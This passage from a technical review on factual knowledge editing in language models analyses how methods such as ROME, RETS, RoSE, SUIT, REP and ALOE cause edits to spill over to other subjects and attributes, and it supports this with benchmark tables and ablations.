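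Edits may also cause bleed-over by distorting the geometric arrangement of a model's entity representations, which is sometimes called representation shattering. If the model derives some facts from this arrangement, distorting it would damage many of those facts at once.

For ROME, this distortion is hard to separate from shared keys. At the edited layer, the edit moves every other subject's representation along the same line, by p·δ. If p were equal for all subjects, the representations would all shift together and keep their arrangement. The arrangement changes only because p differs between subjects, so at this layer the distortion follows from the keys. It could still predict the final damage better than the keys do, since later layers may depend on distances between entities that no single value of p describes.

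Takahashi and colleagues measured distortion more narrowly, for one fact at a time. They divided the change in the model's final representation of the answer by the change in the subject's representation in the first layer. Facts that changed had higher ratios in all six models, for example 1.64 compared with 1.42 in the smallest model with even links. But computing this ratio requires the edited model, so it can't predict damage in advance. The denominator is also the same for all prompts that use the same name for the edited subject, so for those prompts a higher ratio only means that the final representation moved further, which is expected when the answer changes.

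### Drift on general prompts

These studies chose their test facts in advance, so they could detect damage only to those facts. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, searched more broadly. They made ten successive ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, using facts derived from zsRE, and gave the original and edited models the same general prompts. One language model read samples of the responses and described how the two models differed. A second then tried to use that description to identify which model had written new responses.

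On average, about 91 of 200 descriptions passed this test. The edited model often ignored the prompt and turned to politics or human rights in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union. In one group of prompts, the original model described people as entertainers, while the edited model often described them as political figures with Soviet or Albanian ties. The edited model also responded more often as if it were filling in a questionnaire, and was more willing to justify harm. The number of confirmed differences depends on which model judges them, and two other judge models confirmed about half as many. The method found no differences on one set of prompts for a model trained to forget Harry Potter.

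The edits changed Abel Seyler's place of death to "Tirana", Albania's capital, and Mohammad Naseem's to "Tajikistan", a former Soviet republic. Pope and colleagues take the match between these places and the new topics as a sign of spillover. The match is consistent with the new values leaking, although none of the ten edits mentions Belarus. Key overlap could also explain why entertainers were affected, because Seyler was a theatre director and his key may resemble theirs. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers compared the models' outputs and not their keys.

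With 14,336 coordinates per key, as in this model, the typical leak on ordinary text is very small, with p about 0.008. Even if none cancelled, ten such leaks would add up to about 0.08 of one edit's change, which would rarely change the answer to a factual question.

A small side effect of the edits is more likely to appear in a longer response. The models wrote up to 112 tokens per response, sampling each one according to its probability. If the edits gave words related to Albania a 1 per cent chance at each token, such a word would appear in about two thirds of responses of that length, and the model might then continue on the topic. Tests of a single answer would miss most of this. On a standard test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", Pope and colleagues found almost no difference between the two models.

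The edits may also have damaged the model more generally, since its accuracy on facts about similar subjects averaged only 0.80 afterwards. Or one unusually large update could have affected all of the prompts, as happened when the original ROME code used two different keys. The questionnaire style and the greater willingness to justify harm have no obvious connection with the edited objects, although the researchers suggest that the style may come from the question format of the edits.

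To test the key-based explanation, researchers could repeat the ten edits with the same subjects but new objects, such as places in Brazil. If the new values are leaking into other answers, those answers should drift toward Brazilian topics. Researchers could also calculate p at every token of the prompts and responses, then restore the edited layer's original output only where p is largest. If the drift disappears, overlapping keys at those tokens caused it.

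## What happens when the key or its weighting is changed

Changing the key or the matrix C changes p. If shared keys cause bleed-over, the damage should move to the facts whose p has risen. Editing methods that change the key or C can therefore test this explanation more directly than correlations between key similarity and damage can. Most of these methods also change something else, so the most useful results come from ablations, which add or remove one part of a method at a time.

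### Reading the key after the relation

ROME takes its key from the last token of Danielle Darrieux's name. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead takes it from the last token of the relation, which is the word "is" in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". By then the model has processed both the name and the relation, so the key can depend on both.

They chose this position after adding noise to the relation's words in 1,000 prompts and restoring internal outputs one at a time. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an output at the last relation token recovered 2.23 percentage points of the answer's probability on average, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. But this token is also the last one in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word, so a large effect is likely there no matter where the fact is stored.

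The RETS editor uses ROME's formula at this token, with an extra constraint to protect other subjects. On this account, an edit without the constraint should damage other subjects more and Darrieux's other attributes less, the opposite of ROME's failures. Prompts about two people's mother tongues end the same way, so their keys at "is" should overlap heavily. The keys for prompts about Darrieux's mother tongue and her profession should overlap less, because those prompts share her name but not the relation.

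The table's scores are percentages. The last column is the share of questions about the subject's other attributes for which the original answer is still more probable than the edited object. The unedited models score 100 in this column because the researchers used each model's own top predictions as the correct answers.

| Model and editor | Paraphrases | Other subjects | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
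| GPT-2 XL, unedited | – | 78.6 | 100 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS without the constraint | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J, unedited | – | 83.7 | 100 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J, RETS without the constraint | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |

The prediction holds in both models. Without the constraint, GPT-J preferred the edited object for about three quarters of the other subjects but kept most of the edited subject's other attributes. In one example, ROME edited GPT-2 XL to make Lionel Messi's native language Chinese, and the model then named Shanghai Shenhua as his club. After the same edit with RETS, it still named Barcelona.

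This reversal rules out some other explanations. If certain facts changed because they were fragile or logically connected to the edit, the same facts should change no matter where the editor takes its key from. The result also changes how to interpret ROME's good scores on other subjects. ROME and the unconstrained version of RETS both use C, so C alone can't explain why ROME leaves answers about Montesquieu intact. The main reason is that ROME's key comes from Darrieux's name.

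RETS also edits a later layer (36 instead of 18 in GPT-2 XL), which weakens the comparison. Liu and colleagues tried both token positions at a range of layers on 50 prompts. No layer gave scores as balanced at the subject's last token as the later layers did at the relation's last token, which suggests that the choice of layer doesn't explain the reversal.

The value also changes. At "is", the edited output lies on the direct path to the prediction, so the new value may make "English" more probable regardless of the question. In that case, q would also be high for Darrieux's other attributes, and they would be preserved only if p were low.

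### Changing the weighting alone

The constraint in RETS provides a cleaner test. It collects the keys of prompts that have the same relation but other subjects, puts them in the columns of a matrix Kᵣ, and replaces C with

C′ = C + KᵣKᵣᵀ

Only the weighting in p changes, while the layer, the edited key and the target value stay the same. As the account predicts, this restored much of the score for other subjects, which rose from 35.1 to 68.6 in GPT-2 XL and from 23.7 to 65.5 in GPT-J. But the score for other attributes fell by 7 to 8 points.

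A small example shows why one kind of damage replaces the other. Suppose keys at "is" have one coordinate for each relation and one for each subject, and C is the identity matrix. The edited key has 2 in the "mother tongue" coordinate and 1 in the "Darrieux" coordinate. The key for Montesquieu's mother tongue shares the first coordinate, and the key for Darrieux's profession shares the second. Now suppose a simplified version of the constraint raises the "mother tongue" entry in C from 1 to 8.

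| | Original weighting | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| p for Montesquieu's mother tongue | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| p for Darrieux's profession | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Average p² over ordinary text | 0.20 | 0.47 |

The constraint puts less weight on the relation, so the edit depends more on the name. This protects the answer about Montesquieu but makes the edit more likely to change the answer about Darrieux's profession.

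As the last row illustrates, replacing C with another weighting raises the average squared leak on ordinary text, because no other weighting gives a lower average than C. This seems to happen with RETS. Its fluency score, which falls when a model's text becomes repetitive, was 577.4 with the constraint and 626.1 without it in GPT-2 XL, and 542.4 and 618.1 in GPT-J. The lower scores are consistent with larger leaks at ordinary tokens, although the researchers did not measure those leaks.

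### Replacing C with the identity matrix

RoSE, the editor that Liu and colleagues propose in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, replaces C with the identity matrix to make edits work when a user phrases the fact as a question or an instruction. C⁻¹ emphasises directions that are rare in ordinary text, and the key may move in some of these directions when the wording changes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the update's contribution to the layer's output moved an average distance of 26.1 between the edit prompt and other phrasings with C, and 17.4 with the identity matrix. Joint values for several facts about one subject tolerated noise of only about 23, so such an edit could fail with C but work with the identity matrix.

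Liu and colleagues argue that removing C is safe because the keys of different subjects are already almost at right angles. That may be true of the average pair of subjects, but C also limits the leak at every ordinary token. With the identity matrix, the average squared leak over ordinary text is

kₑᵀCkₑ / (kₑᵀkₑ)²

instead of 1 / kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ. In the example used to introduce C, which had 100 and 1 on its diagonal and an edited key of (1, 1), the average rises from about 1 to 25. Real keys may lie in safer directions, so the increase could be much smaller.

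Liu and colleagues tested RoSE on S²RKE, the dataset with several facts per subject, using questions phrased as instructions. RoSE clearly improved on MEMIT-Merge, the editor that gives all the new facts about a subject one joint value. In Qwen2.5, the success rate rose from 75.5 to 86.7 per cent and the paraphrase score from 52.8 to 63.8. Locality hardly moved:

| Model | Unedited | MEMIT | MEMIT-Merge | RoSE |
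|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 64.3 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 65.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 64.8 |

The locality scores are too coarse to show that close neighbours are safe. Suppose one test question in 100 were about a subject as close to the edited one as the iPhone 11 is to the iPhone 16. If RoSE made Qwen2.5 get all of those questions wrong, Qwen2.5's score would fall by only about 0.6 points. RoSE's score is 1.0 below the unedited model's and 0.3 below MEMIT's, so the test can't distinguish harmless edits from edits that ruin answers about a few close neighbours. The same researchers' iPhone example shows that such damage does occur.

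RoSE also averages gradients over several phrasings of each fact when it computes its values. When Liu and colleagues restored C but kept the averaging, both the success rate and the paraphrase score fell, so removing C accounts for part of the improvement. To test whether removing C harms answers about similar subjects, researchers could group other subjects by how similar their keys are to the edited subject's key, then compare edits made with and without C on the closest group.

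### Removing what names have in common

The editor described in *SUIT* changes the key itself. The researchers collected the keys of 10,000 subjects and found the leading directions, those that account for the largest shares of the keys' combined squared length. If the columns of a matrix U are these directions, the new key is

k′ = k − UUᵀk

C does something closely related, but it comes from all the tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text. A direction that is common among names may still be rare among tokens in general, so C⁻¹ would give it more weight. An edit could then activate on almost any name while leaving commas and verbs undisturbed.

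In *SUIT*'s measurements, much of the leak to other subjects passed through directions that names have in common, even with AlphaEdit's projection. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3, the researchers split each key into its shared part and its remainder, and compared the edits' effect on the shared part alone with their effect on the whole key. On neighbourhood prompts, which ask about other subjects, the change from the shared part had 68 per cent of the squared length of the whole change for MEMIT and 81 per cent for AlphaEdit. On the edit prompts themselves, the figures were 28 and 46 per cent. With the new keys, the share on neighbourhood prompts fell to 2 per cent.

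SUIT also restricts the new value to two directions, one meant to raise the new answer's score and one meant to lower the old answer's score. An ablation tests this restriction and the change to the key separately. Specificity here is the share of neighbourhood questions for which the model produces the correct answer both before and after the edit, so the scores are not comparable with the Neighbourhood Score.

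| Editor (Llama 3, 1,000 edits) | Edit success | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| New key only | 96.4 | 77.9 | 74.7 |
| New value only | 99.7 | 83.8 | 44.6 |
| Both (SUIT) | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |

The new key alone more than doubled specificity, with almost no loss of edit success. This is strong evidence that overlapping keys cause much of the damage to other subjects, at least after 1,000 edits. It also weakens the claim that C is unnecessary, because RoSE gives full weight to directions that many keys share, while SUIT gains most of its specificity by removing them.

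The new key lowered the paraphrase score by 11 points. Adding the new value more than reversed that loss, even though the new value lowered the score when used alone. The paper doesn't explain this interaction.

SUIT probably removes more than a single vector common to all names. The directions it removes account for 40 per cent of the keys' squared length in Llama 3 and 60 per cent in GPT-J and Qwen2.5. The removed part also varies between subjects, with a variance of 2.0 among CounterFact subjects, compared with 5.3 for the part that SUIT keeps. The removed part may therefore include features that many subjects share but others lack, such as being a person.

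The new key shouldn't help with Darrieux's other attributes, though the ablation didn't test this. The key still comes from the last token of her name, so p remains about 1 for all of them, and any improvement would have to come from the value.

### Learned keys and gates

The Robust Edit Pathway (REP), which Yan and colleagues propose, makes the key broader. The aim is for an edit to "Slovenia" to work for "Republic of Slovenia" too. REP places a small trained network in front of the edited matrix, which changes a key k to

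k̂ = k + g(k) f(k)

The function f moves the key, and the gate g determines for each token whether to apply the move. Training brings the keys of alternative names closer to the edited key, with distance measured after whitening. REP uses weights that ROME, MEMIT or another editor has already produced, so comparing results with and without it shows the effect of changing the keys. Yan and colleagues varied the gate's threshold and one training weight, but they did not test f without the gate.

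The table shows CounterFact scores before and after adding REP. The network did not see the alternative names in training. Locality is the share of related facts that stayed intact.

| Model and editor | Alternative names | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, ROME | 62.6 → 75.5 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
| Llama 2, EMMET | 60.9 → 82.9 | 93.8 → 92.2 |
| Qwen2, ROME | 62.7 → 75.6 | 95.6 → 91.0 |
| Qwen2, MEMIT | 74.8 → 89.7 | 90.3 → 81.8 |
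| Qwen2, EMMET | 70.5 → 89.2 | 92.5 → 76.4 |

Yan and colleagues describe the loss of locality as slight, which is true for Llama 2 but not for Qwen2, where REP with EMMET gained 19 points on alternative names and lost 16 on other facts. Llama 2's locality didn't change on zsRE, which tests random facts, so that benchmark didn't show even the small losses measured on CounterFact.

Some of the lost locality may not be leakage from the edit. The network changes the key before it reaches the whole matrix, so if the gate opens for a neighbour, the layer returns

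Ŵk̂ⱼ = Wk̂ⱼ + p̂δ

where p̂ is the interference coefficient for the altered key. The neighbour receives more of the edit and also loses part of its own old value, because Wk̂ⱼ is no longer Wkⱼ. The gate may open too easily in Qwen2. With EMMET, the edit also took effect for 87 per cent of names whose tokens the researchers had shuffled into a random order, up from 30 per cent without REP. Users have no need for that kind of robustness.

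ALOE takes the opposite approach and makes the key more specific. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, give each edit an "address" computed from the whole request, including both subject and relation. The edited layer returns

Wk + Σᵢ gᵢ(k) uᵢ

where uᵢ is the change for edit i and gᵢ is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate plays the role of p, but it is not linear. Below a threshold it is exactly zero, so a key that partly resembles the address receives nothing.

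The researchers trained the addresses on paraphrases, which should open the gate, and on other questions about the same subject, which should leave it closed. In a test with 16 relations for the same subject, the trained addresses picked out the right relation in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for the model's raw activations. The raw activations therefore separate the relations poorly, even when the whole request is available.

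Another test used a key that left out the subject's identity. The 632 edits then had only 179 different addresses, whereas the full request gave each edit its own. In a simplified retrieval test, the subject-free key retrieved the right change for 69.8 per cent of edits, compared with 99.8 per cent for the full request. RETS has the same weakness without its constraint, because a key dominated by the relation doesn't distinguish Darrieux from Montesquieu.

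On three benchmarks with 839 to 1,301 edits, ALOE left 98.1 to 100 per cent of the tested answers unchanged. The learned addresses achieved this only with the step that sets each gate's threshold. When Li and colleagues removed that step, locality fell by 96.5 percentage points, so the edits changed nearly every tested answer. The result shows that blocking an edit at other keys protects other facts, but it doesn't show that ALOE's addresses would protect them under a linear update like ROME's. The locality scores also don't measure the subject's other attributes separately, although the researchers trained the addresses to distinguish them.

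### When attention runs both ways

In the models discussed so far, a token cannot attend to the words after it. In masked diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, each token can attend to the words on both sides. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, tested what the subject's tokens take from the rest of the prompt in the first layer of one such model, LLaDA-8B. The layer kept 84 per cent of its effect on the answer when those tokens could attend only to the relation's words, and 21 per cent when they could attend only to one another.

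The key at the end of Darrieux's name should therefore differ between questions about her mother tongue and her profession. If shared keys explain why edits damage a subject's other attributes, an edit at her name should damage them less in a diffusion model than in GPT-J. This would be a good test of the explanation, but the main results cover only paraphrases and other subjects.

A key that contains the relation could make an edit more likely to change answers about other subjects, since Montesquieu's key would then share the words "mother tongue" with Darrieux's. Guo and colleagues measured this with trigger strength, which has the same formula as p. Its average was only 0.03 on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, so the relation's words did not bring the keys of different subjects close together.

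The researchers compared two versions of ROME. The single-view version uses the edit statement in various contexts. The multi-view version also hides some of the relation's words and finds one value and one average key for all these variants.

| Model | Version | Paraphrases | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Single-view | 53.7 | 57.1 |
| LLaDA-8B | Multi-view | 67.9 | 73.7 |
| Dream-7B | Single-view | 72.1 | 74.5 |
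| Dream-7B | Multi-view | 99.2 | 73.0 |

I see no sign that attention in both directions makes edits more specific to their subject. ROME left the Neighbourhood Score at 76 in GPT-2 XL and 79 in GPT-J, while the best score for the diffusion models is 74.5. The comparison is loose because Guo and colleagues don't list unedited scores beside these results, and the diffusion models may have started lower.

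In LLaDA, the two versions differ by almost 17 points on other subjects, even though the average p on neighbourhood prompts was 0.03 for both. The difference could come from a few neighbours with a high p that doesn't show in the average, but the value is the more likely cause. A value that works for many versions of the prompt may do less harm when a small part of it leaks into answers about other subjects.

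Paraphrases show the same pattern in a separate set of 1,000 edits to LLaDA. Their p stayed at 0.61 to 0.62, but the edits' effect on the scores more than doubled with the full set of variants and a second key for reversed questions.

Reversed questions, which give the new object and ask for the subject, show that p still matters. When the key came from the subject alone, p on these questions was 0.08, and LLaDA's accuracy barely changed, from 22.4 to 22.5 per cent. Adding an edit with a key from the object raised p to 0.56 and accuracy to 42.0 per cent. Expanding both edits to many versions of the prompt raised p only slightly, to 0.61, but accuracy rose to 63.2 per cent. An edit therefore seems to need a fairly high p to work at all, and above that level its effect depends heavily on the value.

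### Why specificity costs paraphrases

A linear update affects a paraphrase and a neighbour differently only if their values of p differ. Suppose again that an edit shifts the scores by 10 logits in favour of "English", and that "French" leads by 4 both on a reworded question about Darrieux and on a question about Montesquieu. The edit changes the first answer and leaves the second alone only if p is above 0.4 for the reworded question and below 0.4 for the Montesquieu question. Doubling the strength of the edit doesn't help, because it lowers both thresholds to 0.2.

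Yan and colleagues derive a more general version of this condition for a simplified model with one attention layer after the edit. The whitened similarity to the edited key must be above some minimum for every rewording and below some maximum for every unrelated key. Both limits shrink in proportion to the length of the new value. An edit can satisfy both only if the keys of the rewordings are closer to the edited key than the unrelated keys are, and measurements show that the keys of alternative names often are not closer.

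An edit fails on different rewordings depending on what its key contains. ROME takes its key from the subject's name, so it handles new wordings of the relation well, with paraphrase scores of 96 to 99 per cent in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but it often fails when the name changes. RETS puts the relation into the key and loses about 25 points on paraphrases in both models.

The trade-off is clearest when one setting is changed gradually. In *SUIT*, removing more of the shared directions steadily raised specificity but lowered paraphrase scores and, eventually, edit success. When Yan and colleagues raised the threshold of REP's gate, locality improved, but beyond a certain point the edit worked for fewer alternative or shuffled names.

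The trade-off between paraphrase and neighbour scores is not fixed, however. SUIT's new value recovered the paraphrases that its narrower key had lost, and the multi-view edits to LLaDA improved both scores. These gains are possible because p determines only how much of a value is applied. A value that needs a smaller p to produce the new answer on a reworded question can make up for a narrower key, provided it doesn't also change neighbours' answers more easily.

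In principle, a nonlinear gate like ALOE's avoids the shared threshold, since it can be fully open for a paraphrase and closed for a neighbour with a similar key. But ALOE's gates averaged 0.86 on the original requests and 0.06 on rewordings, so most rewordings never triggered the edit. ALOE gave the new answer on only 22 to 47 per cent of reworded questions. On CounterFact with Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit gave the new answer on 81 per cent but left only about a third of the other answers unchanged. Li and colleagues attribute ALOE's failures to the addresses, because a threshold can keep a gate closed for the wrong question but can't make an address match a wording it doesn't cover.
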